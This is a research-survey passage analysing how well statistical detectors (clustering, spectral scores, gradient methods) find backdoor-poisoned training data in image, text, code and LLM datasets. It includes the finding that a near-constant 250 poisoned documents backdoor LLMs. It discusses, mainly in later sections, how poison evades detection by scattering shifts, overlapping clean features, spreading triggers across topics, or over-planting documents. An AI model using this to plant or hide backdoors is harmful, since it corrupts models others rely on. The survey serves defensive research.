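The faint image used in the blended attack probably produces a smaller shift, which has the same effect as less poison. Clustering caught every image with a BadNets patch, but only 65.6% of the blended ones on average, with a standard deviation of 46 points. With three runs, that means it caught nearly all the poison in two and very little in the other. Close to the threshold, random differences in training can determine whether k-means finds the poison.

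Too much poison can also make detection fail. Activation clustering caught nothing in Yuan and colleagues' tests when poison made up about half of one CIFAR-10 class. When they spread poison equal to 10% of the dataset over five target classes, ε fell to about 17%, and clustering caught between 58% and 99.7% of the poison. SCAn caught nothing in these attacks, probably because it looks for classes that differ from the majority, and half of the classes contained poison.

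### A shift that differs between samples

So far every poisoned sample has moved by the same Δ. Suppose instead that sample i moves by Δ + η_i, where η_i averages to zero and has covariance Ψ. The covariance of the class becomes

Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ + εΨ

If each poisoned sample shifts by a length L in one of m perpendicular directions, with equal numbers in each direction, the average shift is only L/√m long. The poison then adds a variance of about εL²/m in each of the m directions, instead of εL² in one. If 5% of the samples are poisoned and each moves by 4σ in one of five directions, each direction gains 0.16σ². This is below the threshold of 0.32σ² for 512 features and 5,000 samples, so PCA can't find any of the directions.

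Evidence is mixed for the expectation that attacks with a different trigger for each image scatter the shift in this way. Clustering missed the Dynamic attack and the spectral score caught only part of it, while SCAn and SPECTRE caught at least 96% of it. All four detectors caught more than 92% of SSBA, which contained more poison. A network can evidently produce similar features for triggers that look different.

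The WaNet results are harder to interpret. On the road signs, the spectral score caught 54% of the poison, but it deleted half of the dataset, and deleting a random half would have caught about 50%. SPECTRE caught no poison in any of the three runs. Even a poor ranking within the right class would normally catch a few poisoned images by chance, so SPECTRE may have searched the wrong class.

### Overlap with the features of clean samples

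A large shift does little to help detection if clean samples also vary in that direction. Attacks that use correctly labelled images are especially likely to cause this, because the poisoned images show the same kind of object as the clean ones.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests of two such attacks, SIG and CTRL, poison made up half of the target class and the attack success rate was above 95%. SCAn caught 99.5% of the poisoned samples from SIG and none from CTRL. Neither the amount of poison nor a weak backdoor can explain this difference. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to overlap between CTRL's poisoned and clean samples, which do not separate in a plot of the activations.

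The false positives allow for another explanation. On CTRL, SCAn flagged 5% of the clean images, or about 2,375, which equals nearly half of an unpoisoned class or 95% of the clean images in the target class. If the flagged images all came from the target class, SCAn would have separated its clean and poisoned images almost perfectly but deleted the clean ones.

On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE caught all the poison from TaCT, the backdoor that works only on images from one class, and SCAn caught none. On the road signs, the results were reversed. Qi and colleagues conclude that the separation varies between datasets. Class size may contribute. Road-sign classes have between 210 and 2,250 images, so the same amount of poison makes up a larger share of a class, which helps SCAn, but SPECTRE has fewer samples to estimate a covariance from.

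### A backdoor the network has barely learned

All these calculations assume that the network responds to the trigger. In an attack that leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled, if only half of them produce the response, the rest may stay among the clean images of their class, which in effect halves the contamination that the detector can find. SIG had a success rate of 80% on CIFAR-10, where all four detectors caught at least 98% of the poisoned images. On the road signs, its success rate was 53%, and the detectors caught between 39% and 80%.

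Yuan and colleagues tested their gradient-based detector on three weakened versions of a correctly labelled blended attack, which succeeded 12%, 51% and 88% of the time. The standard detector found no poison in any of them. A version that compares each sample with 200 reference directions instead of one caught more than 99% of the poison in the two stronger attacks but none in the weakest. It also flagged 11% of the clean images in the attack with 51% success. A defender might accept a backdoor that works 12% of the time but is unlikely to accept one that works half the time.

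### Changing the training so that poison stands out

Qi and colleagues argue that defenders give up an advantage when they train a network in the usual way and then hope that the poison separates, because the attacker can't interfere after handing over the data. Their method, confusion training, is the one that mixes in clean images with random wrong labels. It minimises

[ ℓ(training batch) + (λ − 1) ℓ(clean batch with wrong labels) ] / λ

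where ℓ is the usual loss and λ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels have more weight than the real ones. The method draws new wrong labels at every step, because the network could memorise fixed ones. It never draws the correct label, which pushes accuracy on clean images below chance. After each round, it discards the training samples with the highest loss and repeats the process on the rest, so the share of poison grows.

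The detector works without a common Δ or any particular geometry, as long as the network can still learn the link between trigger and label when it can no longer learn the link between content and label. On the road signs, confusion training caught at least 94% of the poison in every attack, with false positive rates below 3%. On ImageNet, it caught more than 99% of the poison in three attacks and flagged about 0.1% of the clean images. It also worked on a malware-detection dataset of 600,000 software files.

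The premise weakens when the backdoor depends on the content of the image. Detection fell to 87% in an all-to-all attack, where the correct output depends on the original class, and to 84% for a trigger that adds no artefacts to the image. Detection was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to those two networks being harder to train. With 250 clean images instead of 2,000, the false positive rate rose to as much as 21%.

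### Gradients and products of features

Yuan and colleagues keep the usual training but replace activations with gradients. For each sample, their detector, AGPD, computes how the score of the labelled class would change with each channel of a layer. It then measures the angle between this gradient g(x) and the gradient g(x₀) of a trusted clean image from the same class:

θ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(x₀) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x₀)‖) )

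These angles spread more widely in a poisoned class than in a clean one. AGPD selects the layer and class where the spread is most unusual. Within that class, it repeatedly removes the samples whose gradients lie furthest from the clean reference, and stops based on changes in the distribution of the remaining samples.

Gradients can magnify a small difference in the activations of a layer before the last hidden layer, but they can't contain information that the activations lack. The activations at a layer determine everything the network computes afterwards, so two samples with identical activations and the same label also have identical gradients. At the last hidden layer, the gradient of a linear class score is the same for every sample of a class, so it is useless for detection. Yuan and colleagues found the clearest separation in the later intermediate layers, where they would expect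 some difference to remain.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, AGPD caught an average of 99.9% of the poison on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, and flagged 0.1% of the clean images. It often caught more than 90% with one trusted image per class. When poison made up 0.5% of CIFAR-10, AGPD still caught about 90% in most attacks, while activation clustering and SCAn caught almost none. SCAn did much better with even less poison in Qi and colleagues' tests. The difference may be because Yuan and colleagues gave SCAn 100 trusted images in total, which is too few to estimate the covariance of 512 features.

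Beatrix, the detector compared with SCAn earlier, uses products of features. Suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, but are independent in clean samples and have a correlation of 0.9 in poisoned ones. Δ is zero, so no method based on a difference in means can find the poison. But the product of the two features averages 0 in clean samples and 0.9 in poisoned ones. A single product is too noisy to classify a sample, but the average over 25 independent pairs of this kind would put the groups 4.5 standard deviations apart. Beatrix collects such products in Gram matrices and compares each sample with trusted images of its class.

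The products' normal values are hard to estimate accurately from a few trusted images per class, because a layer with 512 channels has about 131,000 channel pairs. In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with ten trusted images per class, Beatrix caught 24% of the poisoned images on average and flagged 8.6% of the clean ones.

### A comparison from 2026

*SCR* recently compared these detectors on twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The detectors that need trusted images received 30 per class. The table gives the average percentages of poisoned images caught and clean images flagged.

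| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 40.0 / 0 | 65.9 / 0 | 65.7 / 0 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| Confusion training | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| AGPD | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 |
| Beatrix | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 |
| Beatrix with sharpness-aware training | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
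| *SCR* | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |

SPECTRE performed worse than its averages suggest, even though the experimenters gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. On Tiny ImageNet, poison equal to 1% of the dataset puts 1,000 poisoned images next to about 495 clean ones. SPECTRE evidently deletes as many images as there are poisoned ones, so it must catch at least about 505 of them. For two of the attacks it caught 508, which means it also deleted almost every clean image in the class, presumably because its estimate of the clean covariance described the poisoned majority. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poison, its detection rates of 82% or 83% were barely above the lowest possible rate of 81%.

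Confusion training and AGPD did much worse here than in the papers that introduced them. Confusion training caught none of the poison in two attacks on CIFAR-10, three on CIFAR-100 and one on Tiny ImageNet. It had only 300 trusted images on CIFAR-10, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues caught at least 84% with 250. AGPD caught nothing in three of the four CIFAR-10 attacks that use correctly labelled poisoned images. It relies on poisoned images differing greatly from the clean images of the target class, and in such attacks they don't.

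Training with sharpness-aware minimisation improved detection unevenly. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 34 percentage points. Here it raised Beatrix's average detection by 2, 31 and 24 points on the three datasets, but lowered detection of one attack on image frequencies in CIFAR-10 from 100% to 64%.

*SCR* addresses overlap directly, by subtracting from each sample's features the weighted average of trusted images from the same class that best reproduces them. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the remainders r of each class, with one component fixed at zero:

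p(r) = (1 − π) N(r; 0, I) + π N(r; u, I)

The vector u estimates the shift after removing natural variation. *SCR* examines a class only if its u is unusually long compared with those of other classes, and flags samples whose remainder extends far enough along u. Subtracting a plain average of the trusted images, without individual weights, lowered detection on Tiny ImageNet from 99.8% to 44.4%. Without the comparison between classes, the method flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images, because fitting two components to a clean class also produces a nonzero u.

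The low false positive rates understate the loss in the target class. When BAAT poisoned 500 images of a CIFAR-10 class, the screen selected only that class, and *SCR* flagged 2.4% of all clean images. That is about 1,200 of the 4,500 clean images in the class, or 27%, although the cut-off was meant to flag 1%. The comparison also leaves out backdoors with a success rate of 80% or less, so it provides no evidence about backdoors that the model barely learned. The results come from the preprint that proposes *SCR*, and other groups have yet to confirm them.

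### Backdoors and natural features

Each of these replies replaces one assumption about poison with another. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. Robust statistical methods can find outliers because they assume something about the clean data, such as that it is roughly Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and without one a trigger can't be distinguished from any other feature of the data.

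They support this with two examples. In the first, they added hats to some of the cats in ImageNet, and the trained network was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat. The labels were correct and the images fairly plausible. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ordinary ImageNet network more likely to predict "tennis ball", whatever else the photograph shows.

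The same dataset, containing many cats with hats, could result from collectors who happened to include them or from an attacker who added them. A detector that has only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases. Whatever algorithm it uses, it will either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss the attack in the second.

The conclusion holds only when both histories could have produced the dataset. The label "speed limit" on a stop sign is wrong in either history, so a defender who checks labels has evidence that doesn't depend on how images are distributed. Trusted images also provide information from outside the dataset, but a small set often contains no examples of a rare feature. If 1% of the clean images in a class have some feature, there is a 74% chance that none of 30 trusted images has it. A detector that compares the class with those 30 images would then have no basis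 for distinguishing the feature from a trigger.

Results differ on how often natural features cause trouble in practice. *SCR* flagged no class in the clean versions of its three datasets, whereas all four detectors in Qi and colleagues' comparison flagged some clean images when there was no poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that networks trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most kinds of injected backdoor. This supports the claim that trigger-like patterns arise without an attacker, but the finding is about trained networks, not their training data. A pattern can fool a network without appearing in any group of training images, in which case searching the training set would turn up nothing to delete.

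Since some assumption is necessary, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the network's average output on samples with a given feature when k other training samples have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For a backdoor to succeed, g must be low with no poison and high with all of it, so s must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were even stronger than the backdoor, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the backdoor instead.

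To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They then searched for groups of images that most improve the network's output on one another. In all eight attacks, deleting the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of images and retraining brought accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85%, from as low as 11%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 points. A competing method, which assumes that poisoned samples don't help the network with clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight attacks, so the results don't show that the strongest-feature assumption is the right one.

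That assumption also failed in one attack, where 5% of the dataset was poison. Half of the poison was enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding another poisoned image changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The area under the curve for identifying poison was 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in the other attacks. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the dataset instead of 50% raised the area to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by measuring the strength of a trigger they had planted, which a defender can't do.

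## Text, code and generative models

Almost all the results so far come from image classifiers, where the defender can sort the samples by label and search each class separately. The same approach works for text classifiers. Chen and colleagues separated poisoned film reviews from clean ones in an early test. In 2022, *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, introduced CUBE, a clustering defence for text.

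The defender trains BERT on the suspect dataset and records the last hidden state for each text. They reduce these vectors to ten dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear projection designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then cluster the reduced vectors with HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version of DBSCAN. For each label, they keep the largest cluster and delete everything else.

Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They poisoned 10% of the sentences, drawn at random from both classes. If the classes were about equal in size, ε was about 18%. The table shows attack success rates. The last column gives the rate after removing exactly the poisoned sentences.

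| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Writing style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Even after removing every poisoned training example, some attacks still succeed, because rewriting a sentence to include the trigger can change its meaning or confuse a clean model. CUBE came fairly close to this minimum success rate, and accuracy on clean sentences stayed above 90%.

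### When the output is a sequence

A model that answers questions or summarises code doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels. Almost every training sample may have a different correct output, so there is no target class to search. If the defender clusters the whole dataset instead, q in the formula ε = p / (q + p) becomes 1:

ε = p / (1 + p)

Poison equal to 1% of the dataset then gives an ε of about 1%, compared with 9% if it is all in one of ten equal classes and 50% if it is all in one of a hundred. The variance the poison adds, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², is about 8 times smaller than with ten classes and 25 times smaller than with a hundred.

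Clustering the whole dataset also brings in the variation between different kinds of text. If a dataset mixes English with German, or prose with code, the first principal components will probably capture those differences. This is an inference from how PCA ranks directions, but *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states for a set of trivia questions, the clean questions formed two distant groups, and so did the poisoned ones, so something other than the poison apparently caused the main division.

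A language model also computes a separate vector for every token, which is a word or part of one, so the defender has to combine these vectors into one per sample. Suppose they take the average over T tokens, and the trigger shifts m of those tokens by δ. The average then moves by only

Δ = (m/T) δ

If five tokens respond to the trigger, averaging over all tokens reduces the shift to 5% of its length in a 100-token text and 0.5% in a 1,000-token text. Averaging also reduces noise from individual tokens, but not differences in topic or language, which affect the whole text. Using only the last token avoids this dilution if the response to the trigger reaches that token, but its vector also reflects the information the model uses to predict the next word.

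### Spectral scores on code models

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe a Python function in one sentence. They gave every poisoned function the same misleading description. The triggers were a fixed piece of code, randomly generated code ("grammatical") or variable names adapted to each function. Without a defence, each trigger succeeded 100% of the time, whether 1%, 5% or 10% of the data was poisoned.

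They filtered the data with the spectral score, which earlier work on code had extended from one component to k. A natural way to write the extended score is

s_i = Σ_{j=1}^{k} ( v_j · (x_i − x̄) )²

They tried seven values of k from 1 to 50, took features from two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, and removed either 10% or 15% of the data. These 28 settings and nine attacks gave 252 combinations. Earlier work usually used ten components and removed a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. The table compares attack success after filtering with the usual settings and with the best ones.

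| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios and that the best settings lowered attack success by 41.67 percentage points on average. But attack success differs between the usual and best settings in only five scenarios, so the average evidently includes a sixth in which both reduced it to zero.

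The drop from 100% to 4.29% shows how much the settings can matter, but a defender couldn't rely on achieving it, because Le and colleagues picked the best of 28 settings after seeing the results. Their formula also includes only the triggered samples that remain after filtering, which may be few. For example, 3 successes out of 70 would give a rate of 4.29%.

The number of components mattered most when little of the data was poisoned. At 1% poisoning, attack success averaged 11% with ten or more components and 98% with fewer. Attack success was slightly lower with fewer components at 5% poisoning (76% against 82%) and at 10% (90% against 92%), but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

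PCA ranks components by variance, which may explain this, though Le and colleagues didn't test it. At 1% poisoning, the shift adds so little variance that many natural differences between functions may rank above it, so a filter with few components would miss it. At 10%, the shift adds about nine times as much variance and ranks higher, so the extra components mostly add natural variation to the score.

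Neither feature model was clearly better. Average attack success was lower with CodeBERT for the fixed and grammatical triggers, and lower with CodeT5 for the adaptive trigger, but some of these averages were uncertain by more than 20 points. The filter missed different functions with each model, and code length seems to influence the score. At 5% poisoning with the adaptive trigger, the poisoned functions missed with CodeBERT averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for those caught. With CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter than the caught ones, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59. The functions missed with CodeBERT also contained more copies of the trigger than those caught, so a weak trigger doesn't explain why the filter missed them.

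Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78% to 67%, but it also removes more clean data. If only 1% of the samples are poisoned, deleting 15% of the dataset removes at least 14% of the clean ones. Here, the deletion changed the average quality score of the descriptions by less than one point out of 100, but it might do more harm when there is less data to spare.

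### Why the share of poison caught can mislead

Researchers often choose a filter by its recall, another name for the true positive rate. Across all 252 combinations, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with protection against the attack. One reason is that recall ignores how much poison there was to begin with. If p is the poisoned share of the dataset, R the recall and r the share of data removed, the poisoned share of the remaining data is

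p(1 − R) / (1 − r)

A recall of 95% leaves ten times as much poison when 10% of the data is poisoned as when 1% is. Le and colleagues propose using the clean share of the remaining data instead. The correlation between this share and protection was 0.76.

Attacks also differ in how much poison they need to succeed. With 5% poisoning and 15% of the data removed, the best settings left 0.17% poison for the fixed trigger, 0.31% for the grammatical one and 0.33% for the adaptive one. By the formula, recall was about 97%, 95% and 94%, respectively, while attack success was 28%, 4% and 0%. Filtering therefore gave the least protection against the fixed trigger, even though recall was highest there.

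The advantage of the new measure is probably smaller than the published correlations suggest. For a given p and r, it depends only on recall, so it must rank filters in the same order as recall does. But among filters tested at 5% poisoning, where r took only a few values, Le and colleagues report correlations of −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the new measure. Such a large gap is hard to explain from the formula. A defender also can't calculate either measure, because both require knowing which samples are poisoned.

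A smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, raises further doubts. With the grammatical trigger at 1% poisoning, increasing k from 10 to 50 cut attack success from 100% to 50%, but the clean share of the remaining data was 99.9568% in both cases. Random variation in training or a small number of test samples could explain the drop. Attacks with the fixed trigger still succeeded every time.

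### Poisoned code without a trigger

The poisoned functions in these tests shared a kind of trigger and an output. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested detectors on poisoned samples that share neither. Each sample pairs an ordinary request with working code that contains a security flaw. This isn't strictly a backdoor, but the test shows how detectors perform when poisoned samples have little in common.

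The training sets contained 1,200 samples, and Improta poisoned up to 20% of them. Across three models, the best F1 score was 0.34 for the spectral score and 0.40 for clustering. Flagging every sample at 20% poisoning would have scored 0.33. On clean data, PCA followed by k-means wrongly flagged 55% of the samples when using one model's features. Scanning code for known security flaws doesn't depend on the poisoned samples resembling one another, and a tool that does this had an F1 score of 0.70 at 20% poisoning.

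### Clustering the gradients of a language model

Wu and colleagues' method, GraCeFul, filters fine-tuning data for generative language models. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer, the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for each possible next token. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, write this gradient as a sum over tokens:

G = Σ_t (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

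Here h_t is the hidden state at position t, p_t lists the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, and e_t has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient combines all the tokens, as an average does, but gives more weight to those the model predicts badly.

The defender computes a gradient for every sample without first training the model on the poisoned data. They apply a discrete cosine transform, which separates slow from rapid changes across the gradient matrix, and keep the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the entries. PCA reduces these to 32 dimensions. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, then splits the samples into two groups, and the defender deletes the smaller one.

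It isn't obvious why low frequencies should help, because the order of the hidden dimensions is arbitrary. Rearranging them consistently throughout the model would change the transformed gradient but not the model's answers.

Wu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, each with 10% poison and three kinds of trigger. They compared it with a version of CUBE adapted to generative models. The table gives the range over the three triggers.

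| Dataset | CUBE, recall | CUBE, F1 | GraCeFul, recall | GraCeFul, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 40–50% | 87–89% | 93–94% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 36–39% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ | 100% | 25–70% | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| CoQA | 100% | 31–34% | 99.6–100% | 99.8–100% |

CUBE caught all the poisoned samples but also deleted many clean ones. Its F1 scores on FreebaseQA imply that it removed between 35% and 39% of the clean samples, and in the worst case on NQ it removed about two thirds. We would expect this from a method that keeps only the largest cluster when the data form several natural ones.

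The attack success rate was 0% in every case after filtering with either method and fine-tuning. GraCeFul's recall figures on WebQA are consistent with a total of about 340 poisoned samples, so about 40 remained after filtering, evidently too few to keep the backdoor working.

The features mattered more than the clustering method. Replacing hierarchical clustering with k-means still reduced attack success to zero on FreebaseQA, but taking gradients from the model's first layer instead of the output layer left the success rate between 60% and 99%.

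However, these tests may mainly show that GraCeFul can find repeated text. In each test, the poisoned answers were correct answers followed by the same misleading sentence. The model hadn't yet trained on the poison, so it had no learned response to the trigger, but it would predict the added sentence badly every time. The silhouette scores on WebQA fit this explanation, since they were between 0.71 and 0.72 for all three triggers. A simple search for repeated sentences would also have exposed these attacks. An attack with varied or ordinary-looking outputs might leave a much weaker signal.

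### Scoring each gradient separately

*GradSentry*, from a group that includes two of the same researchers, avoids clustering altogether. For each sample, the defender takes the 16 largest singular values of part of the gradient matrix, divides them by their sum to get shares π_j, and calculates their entropy:

H = − Σ_j π_j ln π_j / ln 16

The score is 0 if the gradient has only one direction and 1 if it spreads evenly over 16 directions. Poisoned samples tend to score higher. The defender sets the cut-off at the lowest point between the two peaks of the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there aren't two clear peaks.

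The method caught every poisoned sample in 16 tests on the same four datasets. Its F1 scores were above 97% on three of them and between 70% and 73% on WebQA, where it wrongly removed about 8% to 10% of the clean samples. When more than half of the samples were poisoned, its average F1 score was 98.8%, compared with 50% or less for CUBE and GraCeFul, which keep the larger cluster.

Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned samples have more dispersed gradients because the model has to learn the trigger while preserving its normal behaviour. Answer length could also explain the dispersion. A gradient summed over T tokens has at most T nonzero singular values, so if the loss covers only the answer, the gradient for a short answer can't have high entropy. In all the main experiments, the poisoned answers are longer because they include an added sentence, so these experiments can't distinguish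 the two explanations.

### A constant number of poisoned documents

All these experiments poisoned a fixed percentage of the data, usually at least 1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker may need a far smaller percentage in a large corpus. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a trigger that made the model produce gibberish. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

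Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught a model to comply only with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed. They tested only a few simple behaviours and did not establish whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

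If the number of poisoned documents m stays constant while the corpus grows, ε is roughly m/n and approaches zero. The consequences for PCA that follow are inferences from the earlier formulas, and Souly and colleagues didn't test them. The finite-sample threshold requires a shift of at least about

‖Δ‖ > σ (dn)^(1/4) / √m

The table applies the threshold to 250 poisoned samples with 4,096 features and equal noise in all directions. It assumes that pre-training documents have 1,000 tokens each. The two fine-tuning rows use 250 poisoned samples only for comparison.

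| Clean data | ε | Shift PCA needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fine-tuning samples | 20% | 3.4σ |
| 100,000 fine-tuning samples | 0.25% | 9σ |
| 12 million documents (600-million-parameter model) | 0.002% | 30σ |
| 260 million documents (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.0001% | 64σ |

A shift of 64σ isn't impossible, since documents full of gibberish differ greatly from ordinary text. But real corpora also contain unusual documents unrelated to any attack. Suppose 0.1% of the documents have a rare format that puts them 10σ from the rest. They add a variance of about 0.1σ². To add as much, 250 poisoned documents among 260 million would need a shift of about 320σ, and with a smaller shift PCA ranks the rare format above the poison.

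The poison could still be easy to recognise if the defender knew which direction in feature space separated it from clean data. If the features were Gaussian, a 10σ shift along that direction would let the defender catch nearly all 250 poisoned documents, with less than one false positive expected among 260 million documents. Real features probably have heavier tails, which would produce more false positives, but the defender would first have to find the direction, and that is already difficult.

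Dividing the corpus into smaller groups helps only if the poisoned documents stay together. If all 250 fall into one group of 10,000, ε rises to 2.5%. If they spread evenly over G equal groups, ε stays the same but each group has fewer samples, so the required shift grows by a factor of G^(1/4). An attacker might cause this even spread by adding the trigger to documents on many topics.

The defender also needs a model that responds to the trigger. Training a small model on a random tenth of the corpus would take less compute, but that sample would contain only about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues couldn't install the backdoor with 100, so the small model probably wouldn't learn it, and its features might not separate the poisoned documents from the clean ones.

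Removing 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant 1,000 documents, which would still make up less than 0.0004% of the largest corpus. The defender would then have to remove 90% of them to get down to 100.
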